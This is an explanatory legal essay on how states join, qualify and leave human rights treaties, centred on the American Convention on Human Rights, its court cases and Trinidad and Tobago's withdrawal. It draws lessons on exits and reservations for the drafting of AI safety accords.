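# Reservations, withdrawal and re-ratification in human rights treaties as precedents for AI safety accords

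## What are the legal ways to join, qualify and leave a treaty?

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A state can often join a treaty while excluding a clause, decline an optional part such as a court's jurisdiction, suspend some duties in an emergency, or give notice and leave. States have exempted themselves from parts of the *American Convention on Human Rights*, a 1969 regional treaty of the Organization of American States, and have withdrawn from it, and one state has ratified it twice.

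The same moves matter for AI safety accords, meaning any shared commitment on AI safety between states, companies or both. Treaty experience suggests that how a party can leave such an accord, or join it on its own terms, depends mostly on what the parties wrote down at the start. If the accord is a binding treaty, a state can usually join with exemptions, unless the text forbids them or they would defeat the treaty's central aims. Leaving is harder. The state normally has to use the exit that the text provides, stays bound until its notice period ends, and remains answerable for what it did as a member. If the accord is not a treaty, very little of this applies, and a party can generally leave whenever it chooses.

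### From signature to exit

The main source of rules on joining, qualifying and leaving treaties is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. Most of the vocabulary also comes from it.

Signature is usually the first step in joining a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties under the treaty, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (its central aims). That duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. The Organization of American States' status table for the *American Convention on Human Rights* (1969) shows that the United States signed the convention in 1977 and has never ratified it.

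Ratification is the formal act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty it has signed. Colombia, for instance, signed the American Convention in 1969 and ratified it in 1973. Even after its parliament votes to approve the treaty, a state must deposit a document with the depositary, the office that keeps the original text, receives every later notice and informs the other states. The depositary for the American Convention is the General Secretariat of the Organization of American States. A state that never signed can join in one step by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. Brazil acceded to the Convention in 1992.

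A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for itself. Barbados made one to keep the option of executing offenders from the age of 16, where the American Convention sets the minimum at 18. An interpretative declaration only explains how the state reads a provision. Mexico declared that the Convention's clause protecting life "in general, from the moment of conception" did not oblige it to legislate such protection. A statement that changes the state's obligations is a reservation even if the state calls it a declaration.

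Derogation is the temporary suspension of treaty obligations in an emergency. Under Article 27 of the American Convention, a state at war could suspend the right of assembly but never the ban on torture. It must immediately tell the other members which provisions it has suspended, why, and until when. Denunciation is the formal notice by which a state withdraws for good, as Trinidad and Tobago did by letter on 26 May 1998.

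Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention, a state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other states agree. Otherwise, it has to use a reservation to exclude the parts it does not accept. Commentators sometimes call joining with exclusions "partial ratification", but this is not a legal category.

### The default rules on reservations

Article 19 of the Vienna Convention lets a state make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty, unless the treaty prohibits all reservations, as the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court does, or permits only specified ones that don't include it. If the treaty does neither, the reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

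The Vienna rules largely leave other states to police that last test. Under Article 20, each has at least twelve months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. A single acceptance makes the reserving state a party in relation to the state that accepted. If a state objects, the treaty still operates between it and the reserving state unless the objecting state definitely declares otherwise.

A stricter rule applies to some treaties negotiated by only a few states. A reservation needs every party's acceptance if the limited number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each state consented only on condition that all would apply the whole text. A treaty among a handful of AI powers could well fall under this rule, while one open to the whole world probably would not.

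Under Article 21, a reservation's effects are determined separately for each pair of states. For example, if state A joins an arms treaty with a reservation against its inspection clause and state B accepts the reservation, neither has to admit the other's inspectors. B and a third member, C, must still admit each other's. If state D objects to the reservation but lets the treaty operate between itself and A, the inspection clause does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation. This leaves D roughly where it would have been had it accepted, so the objection does little more than register disapproval.

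Reciprocity gives states some reason to use reservations sparingly, because a state that exempts itself from an obligation to another state can no longer demand the same obligation in return. This deterrent works for inspections or tariffs but is weak for human rights, where a state owes its duties to people under its own jurisdiction and a foreign government gains nothing by treating its own population worse in response.

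In *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994), the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that supervises the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, counted 150 reservations by 46 of the Covenant's 127 parties. States had objected only occasionally, often without specifying any legal consequence, so the Committee declined to read their silence as approval. It concluded that it had to decide for itself whether reservations were compatible with the Covenant. It also held that an unacceptable reservation will generally be severable, meaning that the Covenant binds the state as if it had made no such reservation.

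Severing an invalid reservation is contentious because it holds a state to a clause that the state expressly refused, which is hard to square with the principle that treaties rest on consent. But treating the whole ratification as void would deny the population every protection in the treaty because its government rejected one. The Committee's general comments carry authority as interpretation, but they are not court judgments, and the Vienna Convention contains no rule on severance.

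The remaining rules are procedural. Under Articles 22 and 23, a state must make its reservation in writing and, if it did so at signature, confirm it on ratifying. It may withdraw the reservation at any time without anyone's consent, as Guatemala did in 1986 with a reservation on the death penalty. The timing is somewhat looser in practice. When a state sends the UN Secretary-General a reservation after joining, the United Nations circulates the text and accepts it if no state objects within twelve months.

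The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops international law, worked from 1993 to 2011 on a guide to reservations and left the Vienna articles unchanged. Its report *Reservations to Treaties* includes draft advice from its rapporteur, Alain Pellet, that states should explain why they need a reservation and review it periodically with the aim of dropping it.

### The default rules on leaving

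Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. The American Convention, for example, allows a state to leave with a year's notice (Article 78). Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can denounce only the whole treaty, not a single clause (Article 44 of the Vienna Convention).

Withdrawal ends a state's duty to perform the treaty in the future. It does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the treaty created before the withdrawal took effect (Article 70), or duties that the state also owes under other international law (Article 43). The state can revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the withdrawal takes effect (Article 68).

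Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the default is that a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause. It can leave only if it shows that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

North Korea tested the presumption in August 1997, when it notified the UN that it was withdrawing from the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This was the first such notice since the Covenant entered into force in 1976, according to Evatt's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*. The government was protesting against a critical resolution by a UN human rights sub-commission. It called its withdrawal an act of self-defence that no international rule could restrict, and later said it had no difficulty with the Covenant itself.

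The UN Secretariat's legal reply, reproduced in the United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997), went through the Vienna articles one at a time. North Korea had not joined the Vienna Convention, which in any case does not apply retroactively to a 1966 treaty. The Secretariat still applied the Convention's rules as a statement of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.

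To work out what the parties intended, the lawyers looked at related provisions. The Optional Protocol, which states negotiated alongside the Covenant, has an exit clause, and so does the 1965 convention on racial discrimination. The Covenant itself lets a state withdraw its acceptance of complaints by other states. Since the drafters included exits in all of these, they presumably chose to omit a clause for leaving the Covenant as a whole.

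The lawyers consulted the drafting history of Article 56 to judge whether the nature of the Covenant implied a right to withdraw. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who wrote an early draft, had listed trade treaties, alliances and technical cooperation agreements as treaties that parties could denounce, and treaties that codify general international law as ones they could not. The Secretariat put the Covenant in the second group. The Secretary-General concluded that withdrawal appeared impossible unless every other party consented.

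The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)* reached the same conclusion and added that the rights belong to the people living in the territory, so a later government cannot take them away by leaving the treaty. The argument from the neighbouring treaties seems legally stronger because it rests on what the drafters did. Taken alone, the Committee's added reason would imply that no state could leave any human rights treaty, but other human rights treaties, including the American Convention, expressly allow denunciation.

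If an AI treaty had no exit clause, states could argue over whether they were allowed to leave. An agreement to share test results between government institutes looks like technical cooperation, which Waldock thought a state could denounce. The case for a right to leave seems much weaker for a permanent ban on some class of system, because the commitment isn't meant to be temporary. Negotiators can avoid this dispute by including an exit clause or expressly ruling out withdrawal.

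Article 62 also allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but its conditions are narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. In the Korean case, the Secretariat found that a hostile resolution by an outside body fell far short of these conditions. A general argument based on rapid progress in AI would probably fail too, because states would be negotiating an AI treaty expecting such progress. A state that invokes Article 62 must also notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

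### The inter-American system

The American Convention entered into force in 1978, after eleven states had ratified it. Only members of the Organization of American States can join. Two bodies with seven members each supervise the Convention: the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which receives complaints, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

Ratification automatically exposes a state to complaints before the Commission. Any person, group or legally recognised non-governmental organisation may file a petition against a member state, normally after exhausting the remedies in that state's courts. The Commission investigates, tries to broker a settlement and, if that fails, issues conclusions and recommendations.

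Only the Commission or a member state, not an individual, can take a case to the Court, and only after the Commission's procedure is complete. The Court's judgments are final, and member states undertake to comply with them. A victim can enforce a compensation award through the domestic procedure for judgments against the state.

A state party to the American Convention can choose whether to let the Commission hear complaints against it from other member states (Article 45) and whether to accept the Court's binding jurisdiction (Article 62, unrelated to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention). El Salvador ratified the American Convention in 1978 but accepted the Court's jurisdiction only in 1995. Until then, the American Convention bound El Salvador, subject to a reservation for any provisions that might conflict with its constitution, but nobody could bring it before the Court without its specific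 agreement.

### Four kinds of commitment

The rules described so far apply to binding treaties, which the Vienna Convention defines as written agreements between states that are governed by international law. The title doesn't matter, so a text called a "declaration" can be a treaty and one called an "accord" may have no legal force. AI safety commitments come in at least four forms.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | What leaving means in law |
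|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | States that have ratified or acceded | The other parties, and any court whose jurisdiction the state has accepted | Exit only by the treaty's terms, the default rules or general consent; liability for earlier breaches survives |
| Political declaration | No one in law; the endorsing governments politically | No court; other governments can protest or withhold cooperation | There is no legal duty to end, so a government can drop out at once |
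| Joint company pledge | Usually no one in law, unless the text amounts to a contract | Usually no one directly | A company can usually withdraw at once, without notice |
| A company's own policy | Staff, through internal rules | Management and the board; outsiders only through a contract or statute | The company amends or repeals the policy by its own procedure |

A government's caveat to a political declaration is not a reservation in the legal sense, because the declaration has no legal effect to modify. The duty to respect a treaty's object and purpose after signing it does not apply either. A government that goes back on its public promise faces only political consequences, which may be large or negligible.

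Companies cannot become parties to a treaty under the Vienna definition, so their promises can be legally binding only through national law. This can happen indirectly, for example when a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) writes its safety policy into a customer contract, or when a legislature requires it to publish and follow such a policy. In many countries, a regulator or an investor can also act against a company whose public statements were misleading. A developer is therefore legally safer if it openly drops a pledge than if it quietly stops keeping the pledge while still advertising it.

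## How can a state join the American Convention and exempt itself from parts of it?

A state can exempt itself from parts of the American Convention by attaching reservations to particular provisions when it joins and by declining the optional jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court. The status table of the Organization of American States shows that 25 states have joined at some point. Nine of them made reservations to the Convention's substantive provisions, and three never accepted the Court's jurisdiction. No other state has to approve these choices. However, the Court reads reservations narrowly, and in 2001 it disregarded a condition that Trinidad and Tobago had attached to its acceptance of jurisdiction.

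### When a qualified ratification takes effect

Article 75 of the American Convention allows reservations only "in conformity with" the Vienna Convention and adds no rule of its own. The stricter draft before the 1969 negotiating conference in San José allowed a state to make a reservation only if its constitution conflicted with the treaty, and required it to attach the constitutional text. Argentina objected that this restricted states' sovereign power and wanted conflicts with ordinary laws to count as well. A working group agreed, but a committee rejected the wider wording because it clashed with the duty to bring domestic law into line with the Convention. The full conference then dropped the special rule and, on Uruguay's motion, adopted the reference to the Vienna Convention that the United States had proposed earlier.

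This left it unclear when a state that ratified with a reservation became a member. Under the ordinary Vienna rule, such a ratification takes effect only once another state accepts the reservation, which can take twelve months if none responds. In June 1982 the Inter-American Commission asked whether that wait applied to the American Convention. If it did, people in the new member state might have to wait up to a year before they could use the Convention's complaints procedure.

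The Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered in an advisory opinion of September 1982, which lawyers cite as OC-2/82. It held unanimously that the Convention binds a state from the day it deposits its ratification, with or without a reservation. The argument has three steps:

- Article 75 neither bans reservations nor lists permitted ones, so the only limit is compatibility with the Convention's object and purpose.
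- Article 75 therefore expressly authorises every compatible reservation.
- Under Article 20(1) of the Vienna Convention, a reservation that the treaty expressly authorises needs no acceptance from other states, so there is nothing to wait for.

The second step is the debatable one, because a clause that refers states to the general rules does not obviously authorise anything expressly. The Court defended its reading by pointing to the nature of the treaty. Letting each state decide whether to accept changed terms makes sense where states exchange benefits, but in a human rights treaty, the Court said, states take on obligations "not in relation to other States, but towards all individuals within their jurisdiction". It described the Convention as a framework in which states make "binding unilateral commitments".

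The Convention's complaints procedure supports this, since a state accepts individual petitions by ratifying but must consent separately to complaints from other states. It would be odd for such a treaty to delay protecting individuals until a foreign government approved their own government's reservation.

The official records do not fully match the Court's opinion. The Organization of American States received Barbados's ratification on 5 November 1981, but its table dates the deposit to 27 November 1982, the day after the objection period ended. Mexico's accession also carried a reservation, yet the table dates its deposit to the day the document arrived in March 1981. By the Court's reasoning, Barbados should presumably have counted as a member a year earlier than the table's date.

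Under OC-2/82, objections by other states also have little effect. The Court said that states could still oppose an incompatible reservation through the Convention's judicial procedures. In September 1982 that was a weak safeguard, because only four states had accepted the Court's binding jurisdiction. But the Court soon held that it could give advisory opinions even about a state that had never accepted its jurisdiction.

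### Guatemala's reservation and the rights that states cannot suspend

Guatemala joined the American Convention in 1978. Article 4(4) forbids the death penalty for political offences and related common crimes, but Guatemala's constitution protected only political offenders, so Guatemala made a reservation on related common crimes. It made no reservation to Article 4(2), which forbids extending the death penalty to crimes that do not already carry it. Before the Commission, Guatemala still relied on its reservation to justify the death penalty for related common crimes that had not previously carried it.

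The Commission asked the Court for an opinion in April 1983. Guatemala objected that the Court could not give one because Guatemala had not accepted its jurisdiction. The Court unanimously disagreed. An advisory proceeding has no defendant and imposes no sanction, so it does not need the consent of the state whose reservation is in question. A state can therefore avoid the Court's binding judgments, but it cannot stop the Court from interpreting its reservations.

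The resulting opinion by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, *Restrictions to the Death Penalty* (1983), or OC-3/83, went against Guatemala. Article 4(4) abolishes the death penalty for certain offences that used to carry it, and Article 4(2) bars states from adding new capital crimes. Because "a State reserves no more than what is contained in the text", as the Court put it, a state that makes a reservation only to Article 4(4) can keep its existing capital crimes but cannot add new ones.

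The Court gave two main reasons for following the reservation's text. A state that could later explain what it had meant to exclude would become the sole judge of its own obligations. It could also in effect make new reservations after joining, although the Vienna Convention allows them only at the time of joining. Guatemala's stated justification did not help its case, because its constitution allowed the death penalty for related common crimes but did not require it. Guatemala could therefore have accepted the full ban without breaching the constitution.

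OC-3/83 also tied the "object and purpose" test to the rights that Article 27 protects even in emergencies such as war. The Court held that a reservation is incompatible with the Convention if it would allow a state to suspend any of these rights. A reservation can be valid if it only restricts some aspects of such a right without depriving the right of its basic purpose. The Court found that Guatemala's reservation was of this kind because it did not deny the right to life as such.

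Article 27's list of rights that states cannot suspend gives judges a fixed reference point, which the phrase "object and purpose" alone does not. But it is often still unclear whether a reservation restricts only an "aspect" of a right or defeats its basic purpose. Dominica joined in 1993 on the understanding that Article 5, the right to humane treatment, does not prohibit corporal punishment under Dominica's laws. Article 5 is on the list. Corporal punishment could count as a limited exception to humane treatment or as exactly what the article is meant to prevent. The Court cannot settle the question in a binding judgment against Dominica, because Dominica has not accepted its jurisdiction.

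### What states have excluded

Most reservations in the official table each protect one existing law. Uruguay suspends the citizenship of anyone indicted for a crime that could lead to a penitentiary sentence, a ground the Convention's article on political rights does not recognise. When Venezuela first ratified in 1977, it kept the power to try people in their absence for offences against the state. Trinidad and Tobago reserved the right to execute people over 70.

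Barbados made three reservations of this type. The one on young offenders also covered people over 70. Another concerned treason, which might count as a political offence and so fall under the ban in Article 4(4). In the third, Barbados stated that its law gave defendants no general right to a lawyer at public expense, only legal aid for certain offences such as homicide and rape. Mexico made a reservation to keep its constitutional rule that ministers of religion could not vote, stand for office or associate for political purposes.

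Each of these reservations names an article and describes the law that conflicts with it, so anyone can at least see what the state has refused and check later whether the conflict still exists.

Argentina's 1984 reservation to Article 21, the right to property, mainly limits outside review. It bars international tribunals from reviewing the government's economic policy, or what Argentina's own courts decide about "public utility", "social interest" or "fair compensation". Argentina still has a duty to respect property, but on these points its own institutions make the final decision on whether it has done so. Chile took a similar position in 1990, when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction but declared that neither the Court nor the Commission could comment on the public reasons for taking someone's property.

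El Salvador's reservation is the broadest. It ratified "without prejudice to" any provisions of the Convention that might conflict with express precepts of its constitution. It did not say which provisions those were, so a reader would have to compare the whole constitution with the Convention to work out what El Salvador had agreed to. The draft that the negotiators dropped in 1969 would have prevented this by requiring each state to attach the conflicting text. Dominica did something similar for the clauses on compensation for property and on emergencies.

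Some states made interpretative declarations. Brazil, for example, declared that the Commission has no automatic right to make on-site visits and needs Brazil's express consent each time. If the Convention does give the Commission such a right, Brazil's declaration is really a reservation.

States have since withdrawn or narrowed a few of these exemptions. Guatemala withdrew its reservation in 1986 and accepted the Court's jurisdiction the following March. OC-3/83 had already made the reservation much less useful, but Guatemala explained the withdrawal by saying that its new constitutional order no longer supported the reservation. In 2002 Mexico narrowed its reservation on clergy by removing the reference to an "active" vote, so the reservation still covers standing for office and political association but no longer covers voting. Mexico also withdrew a declaration defending its rule that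 public worship had to take place inside places of worship.

Other reservations have outlasted the circumstances in which states made them. Barbados wrote in 1981 that it was reviewing "the whole matter of the death penalty", but the table still lists its reservation. The statistical studies, which cover many treaties, address how often states withdraw reservations.

### How the Court read Barbados's reservation

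Barbados accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 2000, and in 2006 the Commission brought a case against it on behalf of Lennox Boyce, Jeffrey Joseph, Frederick Atkins and Michael Huggins. All four had received mandatory death sentences for murder under a 1994 statute. Barbados argued that its reservation prevented the Court from examining either the mandatory sentence or the method of execution. It relied on the reservation's first sentence, where it had noted that Barbadian law "provides for death by hanging as a penalty for murder and treason". Barbados thought the reservation covered its whole death penalty system because the law had not changed since ratification.

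In *Case of Boyce et al. v. Barbados* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied the textual method of OC-3/83 to Barbados's reservation. The reservation's sentence about hanging introduced a specific concern, that treason might sometimes count as a political offence under Article 4(4). The reservation did not mention that the death sentence was mandatory for murder or specify whether other sentences or methods of execution were available. The Court concluded that the reservation excluded neither the mandatory sentence nor the method of execution from review.

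This seems clearly right for the mandatory sentence, because the reservation doesn't mention it. It is less clear for hanging, which the reservation does mention. But that mention is background to a reservation about Article 4(4), and the prisoners' lawyers challenged hanging under Article 5, to which Barbados had made no reservation.

The prisoners then won their challenge to the mandatory death sentence. The Death Penalty Project's *Inter-American Court Ruling on Death Penalty in Barbados* (2007) reports that the Court found the sentence arbitrary and contrary to the right to life because it did not limit the death penalty to the most serious crimes. The Caribbean Court of Justice later ordered the resentencing of two other men convicted of murder in Barbados. According to NODAL's *La Justicia de Barbados revoca la pena de muerte*, that court found it indisputable that Barbados had acknowledged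 a duty to remove the mandatory sentence.

The Court did not have to decide whether Barbados's reservation was valid, because reading it narrowly was enough. That approach works when a reservation is specific, but it is less useful when a state makes a broad exclusion, as Trinidad and Tobago did when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

### Accepting the Court, and on what terms

Under Article 62 of the American Convention, a state can accept the Court's jurisdiction when it joins or at any later time. It may do so unconditionally, on condition of reciprocity, for a specified period or for specific cases.

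A second table from the Organization of American States lists the dates of acceptance. Of the 25 states that have joined the Convention, 22 accepted the Court's jurisdiction at some point. Only five did so on the day they joined: Argentina, Chile, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uruguay. Haiti and the Dominican Republic each waited more than twenty years.

Dominica, Grenada and Jamaica never accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Jamaica opted into the separate procedure under which the Commission hears complaints from other member states. Individual petitions to the Commission need no such step, although Jamaica's choice is sometimes described as recognising only the Commission. Dominica listed its refusal of the Court among its reservations, which was unnecessary because a state that says nothing has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

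The states that accepted attached quite different terms.

| Term | Examples | Does Article 62 list it? |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | Costa Rica, Haiti, Panama | Yes |
| Reciprocity | Peru, Uruguay | Yes |
| Only events after acceptance | Brazil, Guatemala, Nicaragua | Not by name, though it resembles a limit to a "specified period" |
| Right to withdraw acceptance whenever the state sees fit | Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador | No |
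| Acceptance lasts until one year after notice to end it | Mexico | Not by name |
| One subject excluded | Mexico, for cases under Article 33 of its constitution, until it lifted the exclusion in 2014 | Arguably, as a limit to "specific cases" |
| Only as far as the national constitution allows | El Salvador, Trinidad and Tobago | No |

Reciprocity matters little in practice because it can only affect cases brought by another state. The right to withdraw could matter much more. Colombia, Ecuador and El Salvador each claimed the power to leave the Court while remaining in the Convention. Peru claimed no such right when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction but tried to leave the Court anyway in 1999, which led to a separate dispute over whether the Convention allows this. The condition in the last row of the table led to the 2001 rulings.

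### Trinidad and Tobago's conditional acceptance

Trinidad and Tobago joined the Convention and accepted the Court's jurisdiction on 28 May 1991. It accepted jurisdiction only to the extent "consistent with the relevant sections" of its constitution, and added that no judgment could "infringe, create or abolish any existing rights or duties of any private citizen".

The condition came before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in *Case of Hilaire v. Trinidad and Tobago* (2001). A Trinidadian court had sentenced Haniff Hilaire to death in 1995 under a law that made the penalty mandatory for murder. The Commission filed the case on 25 May 1999, one day before the country's withdrawal from the whole Convention took effect. The state argued that the Court had no jurisdiction.

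The government argued mainly that because a state may refuse the Court's jurisdiction altogether, it may also accept it in part. It added that the condition concerned only a procedure and left everyone's rights under the Convention intact. The government also had a constitutional reason for the condition. Only parliament could change the constitution, so the executive could not, merely by ratifying a treaty, accept rulings that conflicted with it.

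Trinidad and Tobago then argued that if the condition was invalid, the whole acceptance was void from the beginning. It said it had never intended to accept the Court's jurisdiction in full, so removing the condition would create an acceptance it had never given. It cited the International Court of Justice's 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention, under which a state that objects to an incompatible reservation may treat the reserving state as not a party.

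The Commission replied that the condition was too vague to apply. It might bar every case about a right that the constitution did not protect. It might let the Court hear any case but require its judgments to respect certain unnamed sections of the constitution. Or it might mean only that the acceptance was valid unless the constitution prohibited it, and Trinidad and Tobago had not pointed to any such prohibition. If the condition was invalid, the Commission said, the Court should remove it and keep the rest of the acceptance, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995) when it severed territorial limits from Turkey's acceptance of its jurisdiction.

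The Court unanimously rejected the state's objection. The condition did not match any of the options in Article 62. It subordinated the Convention to the national courts' interpretation of domestic law, and it would have let the state decide in each case how far it had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The judges would have had to consult the constitution first and the Convention only second. The Court held that the state could not rely on the condition, and the case went ahead.

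The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided two related cases on the same day. In *Benjamin*, it recorded the same argument that without a valid condition there was no acceptance at all. In *Constantine*, it again ruled that the state could not rely on its limitation. Judge Sergio García Ramírez confirmed in a separate opinion that the three judgments used similar reasoning and reached the same result.

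The Court has a strong case against the condition, since a court can hardly function if the defendant decides, dispute by dispute, whether it has jurisdiction. Its explanation for keeping the rest of the acceptance is much weaker. At one point the Court describes the "instrument of acceptance" itself as incompatible with the Convention's object and purpose. Taken literally, that helps the state, because it suggests that the whole document was defective.

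Trinidad and Tobago accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and restricted it in the same document. The Court nevertheless relied on a presumption about the state's intentions. It thought it "meaningless" to suppose that a state had freely accepted compulsory jurisdiction and at the same time decided to restrict it.

The judges also differed on how far the ruling went. Judge Antônio Cançado Trindade treated the options in Article 62 as a closed list that prohibits any other condition. This would threaten El Salvador's constitutional condition and perhaps also the rights to withdraw that three states had claimed. García Ramírez addressed only Trinidad and Tobago's wording, which he considered unusually general, and described other limits on the Court's jurisdiction as a separate matter. His reading would still put El Salvador's condition in doubt, because that condition also depends on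 an unspecified conflict with the constitution, but it would not affect more precise limits.

### The dispute over severing an invalid reservation

The Vienna Convention does not say what happens when a reservation is invalid. Linderfalk's *Why Severability* identifies two ways decision-makers have filled this gap. They either treat the state as never having become a party or sever the reservation, holding the state to the treaty without it. *Hilaire* applied severance to a state's acceptance of a court's jurisdiction, where judges must also choose between imposing an obligation the state did not want and leaving it with no obligation at all.

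*Reservations to treaties and the integrity of human rights* develops the objection from consent. It argues that human rights treaties benefit individuals only because states agreed to be bound, in answer to the view that this benefit makes the treaties special. If a person's rights under a treaty come from the state's consent, a court that enlarges that consent creates rights that the treaty did not give.

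Goodman (2002), in *Human rights treaties, invalid reservations, and state consent*, argued that allowing an outside body to sever invalid reservations, leaving the state bound without them, maximises state consent. A government may want a reservation but still prefer joining the treaty without it to staying out. If most reservations are like this, a court that presumes severance will match states' wishes more often than one that treats the whole ratification as void.

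The argument depends on how many reservations are dispensable, and the answer may differ between reservations about courts and reservations about rights. Elena Baylis criticised Goodman's article in a letter to the *American Journal of International Law*, and in their exchange, *To the Editor in Chief*, the two disagreed over what ratification shows about consent. Baylis thought it unclear whether states had consented to outside adjudication and enforcement at all, and she proposed that they define the scope of that consent more carefully when they ratify. Goodman replied that her comments rested on flawed assumptions.

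*Legal Consequences of an Impermissible Reservation to a Human Rights Treaty* supports a compromise proposed by Pellet, the International Law Commission's rapporteur. Courts would presume that an invalid reservation to a human rights treaty can be severed, leaving the state bound by the whole treaty, but the state could rebut this by showing that the reservation was essential to its decision to join.

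On that test, Trinidad and Tobago had a better case than the 2001 judgments suggest. It had attached the condition from the start and for a constitutional reason, and the Convention allowed it to refuse the Court's jurisdiction entirely. But instead of refusing jurisdiction or accepting it for specific cases, it chose an open-ended formula that Article 62 does not provide for. It also called the condition essential in the middle of litigation, when it had an obvious interest in saying so.

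The consent objection seems stronger for a court's jurisdiction than for a substantive right. A state that reserves against part of a treaty has at least agreed to the rest as a package, whereas a state can be a full member of the American Convention without accepting the Court's jurisdiction. If Trinidad and Tobago's acceptance had been voided, the Convention would still have bound it, and individuals could still have petitioned the Commission. But Hilaire would have lost access to a binding judgment, which matters a great deal to someone facing execution.

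Severance is also less drastic where a treaty allows withdrawal, because a state bound on terms it rejects can give notice and leave. But a court that removes conditions too freely may encourage states to leave or discourage them from accepting its jurisdiction. The 2001 rulings cannot have caused Trinidad and Tobago's departure, since the country had given notice three years earlier.

A treaty can avoid much of this dispute by requiring each joining state to say whether it would rather be bound without its reservation or not be bound at all. An AI treaty with an inspection body or a tribunal could require this of every state that attaches a condition. A court would then have a statement of the state's intentions from before any dispute began.

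## Why did Trinidad and Tobago leave, and what followed?

Trinidad and Tobago gave notice on 26 May 1998 that it was leaving the American Convention, because it wanted to hang convicted murderers within the time its highest court allowed. The court had ruled that more than five years on death row would usually make an execution unconstitutional, and the Inter-American Commission would not promise to finish reviewing prisoners' complaints quickly enough. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The state hanged ten people in June and July 1999, two of them in defiance of the Inter-American Court, but nobody else for at least the next 25 years. It remained answerable for how it had treated prisoners while it was a member.

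### The five-year limit on death row

Trinidad and Tobago's final court of appeal is the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a panel of British judges in London that serves several former colonies. In November 1993 it decided a Jamaican case, *Pratt and Morgan*. *Overlegalizing Human Rights* (Helfer, 2002) sets out the case's history. A Jamaican court sentenced Earl Pratt and Ivan Morgan to death in January 1979. Jamaica's Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in 1980 but took almost four more years to give its reasons. The men complained to the Commission and to the UN Human Rights Committee, and had spent more than fourteen years on death row when the Privy Council ruled on their constitutional claim.

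The Privy Council held that hanging them after so long would be inhuman punishment. Some of the delay came from the prisoners' own appeals, but the judges blamed the system that allowed appeals to take so long. For later cases, they set a presumption that the state had to commute a death sentence to life imprisonment if more than five years had passed since sentencing. They thought that domestic appeals should take about two years and a complaint to an international body at most eighteen months.

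The ruling led Jamaica to commute 105 death sentences, Trinidad and Tobago 53 and Barbados nine.

The eighteen-month figure was unrealistic because the Commission and the Committee both worked part-time, and the Commission took 24 to 36 months on average. A prisoner could also go to the Commission first and then take the same complaint to the Committee. Two years of domestic appeals followed by three at the Commission would use up the five years before the Committee received the case.

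Until then, governments had often ignored these bodies' recommendations. After *Pratt and Morgan*, a prisoner could escape execution without winning a complaint, as long as it was still pending when the five years ran out. Helfer counted 3 to 15 death row petitions a year from the Commonwealth Caribbean in 1989–1993, and 22 to 28 a year in 1994–1999. British law firms, often working for free, represented about 81% of the petitioners in the later period.

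### How the government came to leave

Caribbean governments first asked the Privy Council to extend the five-year limit or to exclude the time an international complaint was pending, but it refused in a 1995 case from Barbados. Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago then issued "instructions" in August and October 1997 that gave each international body seven months per complaint. The two governments promised not to execute anyone in the meantime if the bodies complied, but both bodies refused.

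The foreign minister, Ralph Maraj, wrote the withdrawal letter, which the Organization of American States reproduces in full. He said that he and the attorney general had asked the Commission to work within the Privy Council's time limits. The Commission had been sympathetic but had its own procedures and could give no assurances. Maraj wrote that the government respected the Commission's reasons but would not let its slowness "frustrate the implementation of the lawful penalty". He added that prisoners could still challenge their sentences in the national courts.

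He also presented the withdrawal as a way to respect human rights, arguing that long delay made an execution inhuman and so the state had a duty to remove the causes of delay. This argument is weak because the government could also have avoided inhuman delay by commuting the sentences, as it had already done 53 times. Maraj was blunter at the organisation's General Assembly that June, where Inter Press Service reported him complaining that death row prisoners were "abusing" the international bodies by going to the UN after the Commission had turned them down.

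The Convention gave the government no narrower way out. It could not add a reservation after joining, giving up the Court's jurisdiction would not have stopped petitions to the Commission, and it could denounce only the whole treaty. A dispute about how fast one body handled one class of complaint ended the Convention's protection for everyone in the country. Human Rights Watch (1998) raised this objection in a joint letter with the Center for Justice and International Law, which urged the government to reconsider before the year was up. The drafters of an AI treaty could reduce this risk by letting members renegotiate or suspend a single procedure, such as an inspection timetable, without leaving the treaty.

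The Commission's average review time for complaints against Trinidad and Tobago fell from 23 months for those filed in 1997 to 14 months for 1998 and 10 months for 1999. These figures suggest that the Commission could have come close to the 18 months, although they include cases that ended on admissibility, and the Commission may have sped up only because states were leaving.

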